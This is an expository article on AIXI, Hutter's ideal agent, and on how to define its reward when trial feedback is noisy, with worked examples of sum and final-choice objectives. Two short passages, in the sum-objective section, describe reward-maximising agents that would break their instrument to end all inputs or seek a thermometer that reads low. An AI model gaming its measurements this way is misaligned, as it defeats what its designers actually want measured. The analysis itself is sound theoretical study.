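# Defining an agent's reward when feedback is noisy, in AIXI-style theories of optimal behaviour

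## The agent, the task and the noise

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its environment, and it acts to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced the definition in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined sequential decision theory, which finds the best action for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when nobody knows them. No computer can evaluate the definition exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard rather than software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, describes it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence that sums an agent's expected reward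 over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

AIXI takes its reward as given, so somebody has to decide what earns reward and how much. This is easy in chess, where a win earns one point. It is harder when the task is to find a good option by trying several and each trial gives a noisy result. For example, a doctor trying out treatments might want all the patients together to suffer as little as possible, or might want the treatment chosen at the end to be a good one. These aims call for different behaviour, and an agent that maximises reward will pursue whichever aim the reward is based on.

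### The cycle, the reward and the universal prior

In each cycle k, the agent outputs an action, y_k, and the environment then returns an input. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, splits this input into an observation, o_k, which may be anything from a single number to a camera image, and a reward, r_k, which is always a number. The agent learns from both, but only the reward counts towards its success. Hutter separates them because he expects that people will eventually be the environment, or part of it, and will want to decide what is good.

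Success means a high total reward, r_1 + … + r_T, where the horizon T is the number of cycles over which reward counts. The total matters more than the next reward. In chess, for example, if the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one cycle ahead has nothing to guide it for most of the game. Because the agent can seldom be certain what the environment will do, it maximises the expected total, which is the sum of all possible totals, each multiplied by its probability.

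If the agent knew the true probabilities, which Hutter writes as μ, it could in principle calculate the best action by going through every possible future. It does not know them, so Hutter uses the universal prior, ξ, instead. The hypotheses in this prior are programs for some fixed general-purpose computer U. Each program q reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards, so each is a complete theory of the environment. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Every extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones. The choice of U affects the lengths a little, and hence the prior.

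With these parts Hutter can write AIXI in one line. The version in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), with y for the action and T for the horizon, is:

$$y_k := \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{y_T}\sum_{o_T r_T}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_T\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,y_1\ldots y_T)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_Tr_T}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that print this particular sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions. The sequence contains the real past and one imagined future, so a program that would have printed a different past drops out. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the horizon. The sums over o and r average that reward over everything the environment might return, and each "max" in between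 assumes that the agent will pick the best later action given what it has seen by then. The sums and maxima alternate because the action in cycle 7, for example, may depend on the input of cycle 6 but not on that of cycle 8. The "arg max" at the front picks the present action that begins the best plan.

Suppose, as a toy example with invented numbers, that there are only two programs and two cycles. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. Program B is 4 bits long and gives the opposite rewards. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent assigns A a probability of 0.8. If the agent starts with action 0, it receives a total reward of 2 under A. Under B, it receives nothing in the first cycle, rules out A, switches to action 1 and receives 1. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Starting with action 1 gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the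 agent starts with action 0. AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs, which makes the computation impossible.

Later authors often write the definition more compactly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a "mixture environment", the weighted sum of all the environments in the class. Summing rewards is also a convention. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to other utility functions, which score the whole history of actions and observations, so the environment need not provide rewards at all. However, some utility functions have no optimal policy. The paper's example is a single reward of 1 − 1/t, given when the agent first takes a certain action, at time t. The agent should take the action at some point, but it always gains by waiting one more step. The examples that follow all have a finite horizon,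 which removes this difficulty.

### Finding a low value by trial

Hutter applies his agent to several standard tasks, including function minimisation, which means finding a point y at which an unknown function f has a low value. In his examples, y may be a design and production method for a car, with f(y) the cost of making it, or a material, with f(y) its electrical resistance. It may also be a molecule that should taste as much like strawberry as possible, or a painting, with f(y) reflecting how much a certain person likes it.

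These examples differ in how much anyone knows about f beforehand. Engineers can often model production costs well. Predicting a material's properties requires very accurate physics, which may not exist or may be too hard to compute. For the paintings, the only information is the person's verdict on each one shown, because, as Hutter remarks, nobody can yet read the function out of a brain. In all these cases the agent learns about f by trying points, and it has to keep the number of trials small.

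In cycle k, the agent's action y_k is the point it tries, and the environment returns the outcome z_k = f(y_k), where lower is better. Hutter puts a probability distribution over the possible functions, which represents only the agent's uncertainty about which function the environment uses. The environment is not noisy, because it uses the same function in every cycle. To turn the task into one for AIXI, Hutter sets the reward to r_k = −z_k, so that a lower outcome gives a higher reward.

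In each cycle, a simple agent would try the point with the lowest expected outcome. Hutter calls this agent greedy and uses a small example to show how it fails. The function takes one of the values 1, 2, 3 or 4 at each of two points, 0 and 1. The 16 possible functions are equally likely. Both points start with an expected outcome of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the agent breaks the tie by trying 0. Suppose it finds f(0) = 2. Four functions remain, and f(1) is still equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its expected value is still 2.5. Since 2 is lower, the agent tries 0 again. It gets 2 again and learns nothing new, so it repeats 0 for ever.

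In one of the four remaining functions, f(1) is 1, and the greedy agent then loses one unit more than it needs to in every remaining cycle. Trying point 1 once would lose it half a unit more than point 0 on average, and it could go back if the result was bad. (This comparison follows from Hutter's numbers but is not in his text.) Whether the trial is worth the extra half unit depends on how many cycles are left and which of them count.

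According to Hutter, the failure occurs because the information an agent receives here depends on what it does. An agent that predicts the next digit of a sequence sees the digit whether its guess was right or wrong, so it loses nothing by being greedy. But an agent that minimises a function f learns the value of f(1) only by trying 1.

A better agent therefore has to look beyond the next outcome, so Hutter asks what "we really want". His 2000 paper gives three possible answers and models each separately. Under the sum objective, the agent makes the total of all outcomes as low as possible, perhaps with different weights for different times. Under the final-choice objective, only the last action counts, and everything before it is preparation. Under the best-outcome objective, only the lowest outcome obtained counts, whenever it came. Hutter does not regard this variety as a defect in the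 theory, since "minimise" is open to interpretation. His 2003 paper continues with only the sum objective.

### Two kinds of noise

So far, each point has had one value, which a single trial reveals exactly. Most real trials are noisy. The same production method costs more in one month than in another, and two measurements of the same piece of metal rarely agree to the last digit. With noise, the environment draws the outcome z from a probability distribution that depends on y, and the agent receives a noisy reading of an underlying value f(y). When the noise averages to zero, f(y) is the mean of the readings at y.

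Hutter expects noise in most environments. He writes that they are usually not "perfect", because the agent may be dealing with an imperfect human or with a world affected by quantum mechanics or chaos. However, his function-minimisation model leaves out noise, and his papers do not describe the consequences of including it.

In the greedy example, noise means that trying a point a second time gives new information. Without noise it gives none, as Hutter notes in a proof about how long his agent keeps searching. Suppose that each reading is the true value plus an error of −1, 0 or +1, each with probability one third, and that the agent knows this. It tries 0 and reads 2. The true f(0) may now be 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, so the posterior mean, the agent's expected value for f(0) given what it has observed, is 2. As before, the greedy agent tries 0 again. If it now reads 4, only f(0)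 = 3 fits both readings, so the expectation at 0 rises to 3 and the agent moves to point 1. After the first reading, the agent assigns this a probability of one in nine. Noise doesn't always make the greedy agent explore, though. If f(0) is 2, every reading will be 1, 2 or 3, none of which can push the expectation above 2.5, so the agent stays at 0 for good.

Noise can arise in two ways, and the difference will matter for the reward. An action might return 3 half the time and 5 half the time. If the action is a medical treatment and the number is how many days a patient's fever lasts, the readings are correct and the outcome itself varies. But the action could also be a cooling setting for a cold store, with the number a temperature in degrees. If the store is always at exactly 4 degrees and a faulty thermometer reads one degree too low or too high, the variation comes entirely from measurement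 error.

An agent that receives one number per action cannot tell the hospital from the cold store, however many trials it runs, because any sequence of threes and fives has the same probability in both. In the hospital, a reading of 3 means that a patient was well again after three days, and no patient had a fever that lasted the mean of four days. In the cold store, the temperature is always 4 degrees, so a reading of 3 is noise.

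Many tasks mix real changes in what is being measured with errors in measuring it, or leave it unclear which is present. When the person in Hutter's example likes a painting on Monday and dislikes it on Tuesday, their taste may have changed, or they may have misreported it on one of the days. Extra observations can help. If two thermometers in the same room disagree at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong. An agent that receives only one reading per cycle cannot make this kind of comparison.

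Noise also adds a possible answer to Hutter's question. Without noise, the reading equals f(y), so it makes no difference which of them the agent is supposed to keep low. When noise makes them differ, one option is the underlying-value objective, which counts f(y) and ignores the readings.

### The prior for functions and the prior for everything

Before any of these objectives can guide an agent, the agent needs hypotheses under which noisy readings are possible. Hutter's special prior for function minimisation does not contain any. It gives a series of points and readings the probability

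$$\xi^{FM}(y_1 z_1\ldots y_n z_n) := \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_i)=z_i\text{ for every }i}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The condition under the sum requires the program to print z_i for each trial when given only the point y_i. Such a program is a mathematical function, so it has one value at each point. If the series contains the same point twice with two different readings, no program qualifies, so the sum has no terms and the probability is zero. Hutter states this property and counts it as an advantage, because the prior then contains all the general knowledge that anyone has about minimising a function, and he is right when there is no noise.

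If an agent assumes that its readings are exact, noise can make its predictions undefined after two trials. The agent in the cold store reads 3 degrees, keeps the setting and reads 5, a result to which its prior gave zero probability. To predict the next reading, it has to divide the probability of the longer series by the probability of the series so far. This is zero divided by zero, so the agent has no expectation to minimise. An agent that never returned to the same setting would avoid the contradiction, but it would still treat every reading as exact and would mistake a reading that was low only because of noise for a truly low value. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the general rule that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

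AIXI's general prior has a looser condition. A program qualifies if it outputs the whole series of inputs when given the whole series of actions, so it may return a different input when an action is repeated. Hutter considered using this condition for function minimisation and saw no reason to. He also judged that it would do little harm, because the agent could soon learn that the environment is a fixed function, which is a small piece of information. Little is therefore lost by giving up the special prior when feedback is noisy.

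It may seem odd that the general prior can represent chance at all, since each of its programs is deterministic. The explanation lies in the number of programs. Take a short program of 100 bits that reads further bits from its own tape and prints 3 for every 0 and 5 for every 1. To print ten readings it needs ten more bits, so each particular series of ten comes from a program of 110 bits with a weight of 2^(−110). There are 1,024 such series, and together their programs weigh 2^(−100), exactly as much as a single hypothesis of 100 bits that says "toss a fair coin each time". After any number of readings, half of the surviving weight in this family goes to programs that print 3 next and half to programs that print 5. The family as a whole predicts like a coin, although none of its members contains one. (The figures are only an illustration, but the construction is the one on which Hutter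 relies.)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the same point with a cat behind one of two doors. Someone who believes with probability 0.6 that the cat is behind the first door has a probabilistic belief over two possibilities, both of which are deterministic.

In general, the weighted sum over deterministic programs equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted sum over all probabilistic environments of a very broad computable kind. Each environment ρ in the second sum has weight 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that describes ρ. For sequence prediction, which involves no actions, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) removes the constant factor and proves that the two ways of building a prior give exactly the same class of priors. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) concludes that an agent that believes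 only in computable environments acts just like one with beliefs over a much larger set that includes randomness. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which develops a version of AIXI that a computer can run, relies on the same equivalence when it states that AIXI can handle stochastic environments.

A rule's weight depends on its own length, not on the length of the data. A thousand noisy readings may be impossible to compress, even though the rule behind them, "4 degrees, plus or minus one", fits on a line. Hutter assumes that noisy worlds generally have simple laws despite their disorderly records. The prior then gives the right law a fair weight from the start, and the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that, for sequences of binary digits, the expected squared errors of the predictions sum over all time to at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant.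 For a law of 1,000 bits, that is about 350 plus the constant, however long the sequence. Hutter states that the sum is also finite for an agent that acts. The guarantee covers only the inputs that follow the agent's actual actions, so it doesn't cover points the agent hasn't tried.

In both the hospital and the cold store, AIXI would come to expect 3 and 5 with equal probability. It would not learn which place it was in. Its hypotheses include both, but they give every series of readings the same probability, so no reading changes their relative probability from what the prior assigned. Apart from the weights of the programs, AIXI's formula contains only actions, observations and rewards, so whether a 3 was a quick recovery or a bad thermometer can matter only if the reward reflects the difference.

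## Rewarding every outcome: the sum objective

The sum objective counts every reading towards the agent's success. With this objective, a designer can often ignore whether the noise is in the outcomes, as in the hospital, or in the instrument, as in the cold store. The drawback is that poor readings count against the agent even in trials it makes only to learn.

### The weighted sum

Hutter's 2000 paper gives each cycle k a weight α_k, which is zero or more, and defines an agent that minimises the expected value of α_1 z_1 + … + α_T z_T. In cycle k it chooses

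$$y_k := \arg\min_{y_k}\sum_{z_k}\cdots\min_{y_T}\sum_{z_T}\,(\alpha_1 z_1+\cdots+\alpha_T z_T)\;\mu(y_1z_1\ldots y_Tz_T)$$

This has the same structure as AIXI's formula, with weighted readings in place of rewards, "min" in place of "max" and the true probabilities μ in place of the universal prior.

With α_k = 1 for all k, every cycle counts the same. Hutter also offers exponentially growing weights, α_k = e^(γ(k−T)) with γ > 0, for cases where early trials should count for less. The last cycle then has weight 1, and each earlier cycle's weight is smaller than the next one's by a factor of e^γ. With ten cycles and γ = 0.5, the first cycle has a weight of about 0.01 and the fifth about 0.08. As γ approaches zero, the weights become equal. As γ grows without limit, only the last cycle counts, which is the final-choice objective. Hutter thought the final-choice objective would suit most applications.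 He suggested equal weights for the paintings, presumably because the person has to look at every one.

### From readings to rewards

Hutter expresses this task as reward maximisation by setting the reward to r_k = −α_k z_k. He proves that an agent that knows the true probabilities μ and maximises its expected total reward takes the same actions as the function-minimising agent above.

The proof takes three steps. First, the reading determines each reward, so any sequence in which some reward differs from −α_k z_k has probability zero, and only the sums over readings remain in the formula. Second, the minus sign turns every "max" into a "min". Third, the reward-maximising agent counts terms only from the present cycle on, while the function-minimising agent counts them from cycle 1, but the earlier terms are already fixed and cannot affect the choice. Hutter gives the proof for functions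 without noise, but it also holds for a noisy μ because none of the steps requires a repeated action to return the same reading.

AIXI does not know μ. *From AGI to ASI* describes it as initially uncertain about both the reward function and the environment's behaviour, so it has to learn that low readings earn high rewards. Equal weights make this easy because every cycle supplies one example of the rule. Hutter therefore expects no problem when the universal prior replaces μ, though he does not prove it. The observation can be empty, since the reward already contains the reading. With growing weights, AIXI also has to learn how the weight depends on the cycle, which Hutter considers simple as long as γ and T have short descriptions.

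The minus sign can lead the agent to end its interaction with the environment. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop printing, so the probabilities of all possible next inputs can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more inputs and take no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward for ever. If all rewards are negative, zero is the best reward available, so an agent that knows its environment will choose an action that certainly ends the interaction, if there is one. If rewards are never negative, it avoids such actions if some other action has a positive value.

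Readings z_k between 1 and 4 give rewards −z_k between −4 and −1, so this agent would gain by breaking the instrument if that stopped all further inputs. Adding 4 to each reward removes this incentive, because r_k = 4 − z_k lies between 0 and 3. In an environment that never stops, the constant adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions from the history), so it doesn't change which policy is best. If noise can push a reading up to 5, the constant must be at least 5, and if the errors have no upper limit, no constant is large enough.

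### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose that the error in each reading averages zero, whatever has happened so far and whichever action the agent takes. Then every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_1 z_1+\cdots+\alpha_T z_T]=\mathbb{E}[\alpha_1 f(y_1)+\cdots+\alpha_T f(y_T)]$$

The left side is the expected total of the readings, and the right side is the expected total of the underlying values. The agent picks y_k before the error in z_k occurs, so it cannot choose an action to suit the error, and the reading equals f(y_k) on average. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on each other, so the two expected totals are equal. This argument is standard probability and does not appear in Hutter's papers. It holds even if the errors are larger for some actions than for others, or grow over time.

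Under the sum objective, all policies rank in the same order whether the reward is the reading or the underlying value. In the hospital, ten patients on a treatment with a mean of four days of fever have an expected total of 40 days. In the cold store, ten readings at the 4-degree setting have an expected total of 40 degrees, which is also the exact total of the true temperatures. An agent that minimises the expected total of its readings therefore minimises what the designer cares about in both places, and the designer need not know which kind of noise is present.

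The errors must average zero given the history, which is stricter than averaging zero before the first reading. Suppose a cold store has two settings, both of which keep it at exactly 4 degrees. Each setting has its own thermometer, with a permanent error of +1 or −1 decided by a coin toss, so the expected error before the first reading is zero. An agent that minimises its total reading will stay where it is if it reads 3 and try the other setting if it reads 5. Over ten cycles, looking for a thermometer that reads low brings its expected total reading down to ½ × 30 + ¼ × 32 + ¼ × 50 = 35.5, although the true total is 40 whatever it does. Errors that are always in the same direction can do more damage, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* shows that Bayesian agents that try to correct for false rewards may still do almost as badly as possible.

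The sum objective also ignores everything about the noise except its mean. The agent is indifferent between a treatment under which the fever always lasts four days and one under which it lasts one day or seven with equal probability. This would be right if the spread came from a bad thermometer. But in the hospital the fevers really do differ in length, and a designer may well think that a seven-day fever is more than seven times as bad as a one-day fever. That designer has to know which kind of noise is present after all, and put a different number into the reward.

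### When a trial pays for itself

The agent that minimises the sum does not get stuck as the greedy agent does, provided that enough cycles remain. In the greedy example, the agent has found f(0) = 2, and f(1) is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose n cycles remain, all with equal weight. If the agent stays at 0, the sum over those cycles is 2n. If it tries 1, the first cycle adds 2.5 on average. The agent then keeps the better of the two points, which adds 1 per cycle with probability one quarter and 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average. The expected sum is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1), which is less than 2n only if n is greater than 3. With three cycles left, both plans give an expected sum of 6. With ten left, exploring gives 18.25 and staying gives 20.

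These totals are not in Hutter's text, but they agree with a general condition in his 2000 paper. There, trying one new point in cycle t beats never trying another if

$$\alpha_t+\alpha_{t+1}+\cdots+\alpha_T \;>\; \alpha_t\,\frac{\langle f^-\rangle}{\langle f^+\rangle}$$

Here ⟨f⁺⟩ is the expected amount by which the new point improves on the best one so far, counting zero if it does not, and ⟨f⁻⟩ is the expected amount by which it is worse. In the example they are 0.25 and 0.75, so the ratio ⟨f⁻⟩/⟨f⁺⟩ is 3. With equal weights, the left side is the number of cycles remaining. Under the universal prior, an improvement always has some probability, so ⟨f⁺⟩ is always above zero and a long enough horizon always justifies another trial. Hutter concludes that the agent will test every point if there are finitely many and the horizon is long enough. He adds that there are no rigorous results on how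 good the agent's guesses are when μ is unknown.

Noise makes each trial less informative. Suppose, in the same example, that the agent knows f(0) = 2 exactly but that readings at 1 carry the earlier error of −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. If the agent takes one reading at 1 and then always chooses the point with the lower posterior mean, the expected value of f in each later cycle is 1.83 instead of 1.75, and the trial lowers the expected total only if n is greater than 4. If the agent may take further readings, the trial already lowers the expected total when n is 4, but by only about 0.13, compared with 0.25 without noise.

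With larger noise, the agent needs many readings. Let σ be the standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors, and Δ the difference between the means of two actions. If the errors are independent, the average of m readings has a typical error of σ/√m, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of σ√(2/m). Δ is twice this error when m is 8σ²/Δ². The factor of 8 depends on the desired confidence, but the number of readings always grows in proportion to σ²/Δ². In a cold store where each reading is one degree too high or too low, σ is 1, so separating two settings that differ by one degree takes about eight readings of each. If they differ by a tenth of a degree, it takes about 800.

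Under the sum objective, the slow case is less serious than it looks from these figures. The agent loses 8 degrees in total by taking eight readings at a setting that is one degree worse, and 80 degrees by taking 800 readings at a setting that is a tenth of a degree worse. The second test takes a hundred times as many readings but loses only ten times as much. With a horizon of 1,000 cycles, the agent could not complete the second test, but it would lose only 100 degrees by choosing the worse setting every time. Actions that are hard to tell apart are also nearly equally good, so an agent scored on its total loses little per cycle by confusing them.

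### Rewards of a single bit

The doctoral thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) examines an extreme case of noisy reward, in which each reward r between 0 and 1 is replaced with a random bit that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. A cost z between 1 and 4 fits this scheme after rescaling to r = (4 − z)/3. The bit's average is r, so the argument about zero-mean errors suggests that an agent maximising the expected total should be able to use the bits in place of the original rewards.

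Catt proves that the expected total stays exactly the same under two conditions. The next observation and reward must not depend on past rewards, given the past actions and observations, and the policy must ignore past rewards. The first condition holds for the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which the next input depends on the current observation, the last few observations or a hidden state. When both conditions hold, the best policy for the original problem is also the best for the version with bits. Catt's theorem uses a more complicated formula for the probability of the bit. With the simple random bit, the result follows from linearity, because replacing rewards with bits then leaves the actions and observations unchanged.

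The second condition is harder to meet in function minimisation. As Catt acknowledges, one would expect a policy that aims at high reward to depend on past rewards, and an agent that learns f from its rewards alone has no other information to use. Hutter remarks that it makes no difference whether the observation repeats the reading or is left empty, which is true when rewards are exact. It does make a difference when rewards are bits, because an agent that sees the full reading can learn from it and treat the bit only as its score, while an agent with an empty observation has to learn from the bit.

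If a history records only one bit for each reward, no choice of bits can preserve the value in every environment. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1 and determines what follows. After a 0, every later reward is 1. After a ½, later rewards average two thirds, and after a 1 they average one third. One bit has only two values, so at least two of these three cases get the same record, although their futures differ in value. The theorem concerns exact equality, and Catt leaves open whether bits could preserve the value approximately.

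Catt shows that a Bayesian mixture over environments with binary rewards still has a property called dominance, which means that it assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each environment in the class assigns to it. Dominance ensures that the mixture's predictions converge as AIXI's do. It also holds if one first forms the mixture and then replaces its rewards with bits. These results apply to AIXI's mixture, so an agent of this kind can learn from the noisiest possible reward in the long run.

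Converting rewards to bits can make the agent need a much longer run. Suppose that two actions always give rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 (this example is not Catt's). With exact rewards, the agent needs one reading of each to tell which is better. After conversion to bits, σ² is about 0.25 and Δ is 0.1, so by the rule above the agent needs about 200 readings of each action. It loses about 20 units of reward by taking the worse action 200 times.

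Catt also considers sending the reward as several bits, one per cycle, which preserves its full value but turns one cycle into many. An agent that adds up these bits with equal weight can prefer the smaller reward. For example, the binary number 100 is larger than 011, but its bits sum to 1, while those of 011 sum to 2. Catt therefore gives each bit half the weight of the one before. The expected total then matches the original, as long as the policy ignores the actions it took while the bits were arriving.

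### Paying for early trials

In Catt's scheme the meaning of the bits determines the right weights, but in function minimisation the weights must reflect how much each trial matters to somebody. Equal weights are right when every trial has the same consequences, as when each trial treats one patient. They are wrong for a car maker that tests designs before mass-producing one. With two cycles left in the greedy example, the equal-weight agent stays at 0, because staying gives a smaller sum (4) than exploring (4.25). If the last cycle stands for the production of 1,000 cars, staying is a mistake. Giving that cycle a weight of 1,000 corrects it, since the weighted sum is then 2,002 for staying and 1,752.5 for exploring. Exploring is better whenever the last weight is more than twice the one before.

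Weights that fall over time have the opposite effect. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard form of AIXI's value as a sum of discounted rewards, in which each cycle has its own weight. If each weight is a fixed fraction δ of the one before, the weights from any cycle on add up to at most 1/(1 − δ) times that cycle's weight. Hutter's condition requires this total to be more than three times that cycle's weight, so if δ is two thirds or less, the agent never tries point 1, even with an infinite horizon. It settles at 0 as the greedy agent does, although it has maximised its expected reward correctly.

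When the stakes are known, as with the number of cars, the designer can use them to set the weights. For the paintings, someone has to decide how many dull ones today are worth a better one next month. The equivalence proof holds for any nonnegative weights, so it cannot be used to make that choice.

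## Rewarding only the last choice: the final-choice objective

A car maker may build ten prototypes and then produce one design for years. The prototypes cost very little compared with 100,000 finished cars, so the maker mainly wants the final design to be cheap to build. The final-choice objective fits this case. It is the weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the last cycle and 0 on all the others, so the agent minimises the expected value of z_T alone. Earlier trials matter only because of what the agent learns from them.

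Hutter gives no reason for thinking that this objective probably suits most applications, but most of his examples fit it. Someone looking for a material with low resistance, or a molecule that tastes of strawberry, can measure many bad candidates in a laboratory without much harm, and will then use one.

If the errors average to zero, the last reading equals f(y_T) on average. The agent should therefore finish with the action that has the lowest posterior mean and use all its earlier trials to make that mean as low as possible.

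### Without noise, the agent never repeats a trial

Hutter shows that, without noise, an agent with this objective doesn't repeat a point until the last cycle, when it returns to the best one it has found. Repeating a point earlier would give the same reading, so the agent would learn nothing. Trying a new point might reveal a better one, and a poor result doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because only the last choice counts.

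Hutter's condition for trying a new point gives the same answer. Before the last cycle, the weight α_t of the present trial is zero, so the right side of the condition is zero, while the left side is 1. A new point is worth trying whenever it has any chance of improving on the best so far. In the greedy example, one trial of point 1 lowers the expected final value from 2 to 1.75, so the final-choice agent tries it even if only one cycle is left before the last. The equal-weight agent tries it only if more than three cycles remain.

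The result has two small exceptions. If the agent already knows that no untried point can be better, it has no reason to test any of them, as Hutter notes. And in the last cycle it may prefer a point that it has never tried. If there are only two cycles and the first gives f(0) = 3, the agent should finish with point 1, whose expected value is 2.5. (Hutter doesn't mention this case, but it follows from his condition.)

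### With noise, repetition can be the best use of a trial

Hutter's argument fails when feedback is noisy, because a second reading then gives new information. The following example is not from the literature. The agent knows that option A fails with probability 0.5. Option B is new, and the agent considers it equally likely that B fails with probability 0.4 or 0.7. A failure gives a loss of 1 and a success a loss of 0, so the underlying value of each option is its failure rate. B's expected failure rate is initially 0.55, so an agent that had to choose immediately would take A.

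Suppose the agent can try B once before choosing. B succeeds with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45. A success raises the probability that B is the good version from ½ to 0.3/0.45 = ⅔, which lowers B's expected failure rate to ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.7 = 0.5. This equals A's rate, so the agent gains nothing by switching to B. A failure raises B's expected failure rate, so A remains the better choice. The trial therefore has no value, because the agent can choose A after either result.

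Two trials do have value. B succeeds twice with probability ½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.225. The probability that B is the good version is then 0.18/0.225 = 0.8, and its expected failure rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The agent now chooses B. After any other result it keeps A, so the expected failure rate of its final choice is 0.225 × 0.46 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.491. More trials lower it further:

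| Trials of B | When the agent chooses B | Expected failure rate of the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.500 |
| 1 | never (a success gives a tie) | 0.500 |
| 2 | after two successes | 0.491 |
| 3 | after at least two successes | 0.489 |
| 4 | after at least three successes | 0.485 |
| 10 | after at least six successes | 0.473 |

If the agent could find out for certain which version B was, the rate would be ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.45. The agent approaches this limit only by trying the same option repeatedly, which Hutter's noise-free agent never does.

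The first trial is worth nothing, while the second is worth 0.009. Economists have known since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that the first piece of information need not be the most useful. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the usual explanation. When there are finitely many actions, each one is best for a range of beliefs, and a little information may change the agent's belief without taking it out of that range. Here, A is the best choice as long as the probability that B is good is below ⅔. The agent starts at ½, and one success raises this probability only to ⅔, the edge of that range.

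This also affects how an agent should divide its trials among several new options. Suppose there is a second new option, C, whose failure rate has the same two possible values as B's but is independent of it. If the agent has two trials and tests B and C once each, as the noise-free rule prescribes, neither option can end up with an expected failure rate below 0.5, so both trials are wasted. If it tests B twice and ignores C, the expected failure rate of its final choice falls to 0.491. Frazier and Powell describe the same effect in general in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some of them completely is often better than spreading the trials equally.

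However, the agent shouldn't always repeat, because with noise, whether to repeat depends on the earlier readings. Suppose it has three trials and B fails in the first. Two more trials of B would lower the expected final failure rate by only about 0.002, whereas two trials of C would lower it by 0.009, so the agent should switch to C. More trials of B help so little because the agent would choose B only if both succeeded, which has a probability of about 0.19, and B's expected failure rate would then be 0.491, barely below A's.

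All these figures leave out failures during the trials. The first trial of B causes 0.05 more failures on average than using A would. The second adds none if the agent tries B again only after a success, because the two options then have the same expected failure rate. Together, the trials therefore add 0.05 failures on average and prevent 0.009 each time someone uses the final choice, so they reduce total failures if people will use it at least six times. A car design is used thousands of times, so ignoring failures during the trials is a good approximation. It is a bad one for a doctor with five patients left to treat, so the trials then need their own weights.

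### AIXI is not told what the trials are for

So far, the agent has known that its task is to make the last reading low. AIXI has to learn this from its rewards. Under the final-choice objective, these are all zero until the last, which is r_T = −z_T. Hutter noticed that this causes a problem, because AIXI receives a reading in every cycle but no sign that its final reward will depend on one, and that reward comes only after its last decision.

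Suppose two programs describe the function f in the same way, but one gives a final reward of −z_T and the other gives +z_T. Their outputs are identical until the last cycle, so no reading can eliminate either of them. They are also about equally long, so they have similar weights. AIXI could therefore know f perfectly and still have no good reason to prefer its lowest value to its highest. A third program, which never gives any reward, also survives and is probably shorter than both. These programs are an illustration and do not come from Hutter. His special agent for function minimisation avoids the problem because the objective is part of its formula.

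His remedy is to have AIXI minimise many functions in succession. With N functions and T cycles for each, AIXI receives a reward that depends on a reading in cycles T, 2T and so on up to NT. The functions differ, but the rule connecting the last reading to the reward stays the same, so AIXI can learn it from the first few functions and use it for the rest.

Suppose the last reading for the first function is 3 and the reward is −3. This eliminates the rule r = z but leaves r = −z, r = z − 6 and the rule that the reward is always −3. If the second function ends with a reading of 2 and a reward of −2, only r = −z remains of these three. Noise doesn't slow the elimination of rules, because the reward depends on the reading and not on the underlying value. But the agent has to see the reading. If its observations were empty, which is harmless under the sum objective, it would receive only zeros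 until the end.

Hutter compares the situation to learning chess from wins and losses alone. One game is not enough, because its result comes at the end and can only help in later games. A win, loss or draw carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. If the rules of a game take 1,000 bits to describe, learning them would take at least 630 games. Hutter considers even this kind of estimate far too optimistic, since a beginner loses nearly every game and learns little from each loss. Function minimisation should be much easier, because the rule for the reward is short and each final reward is a number that can rule out many alternatives at once.

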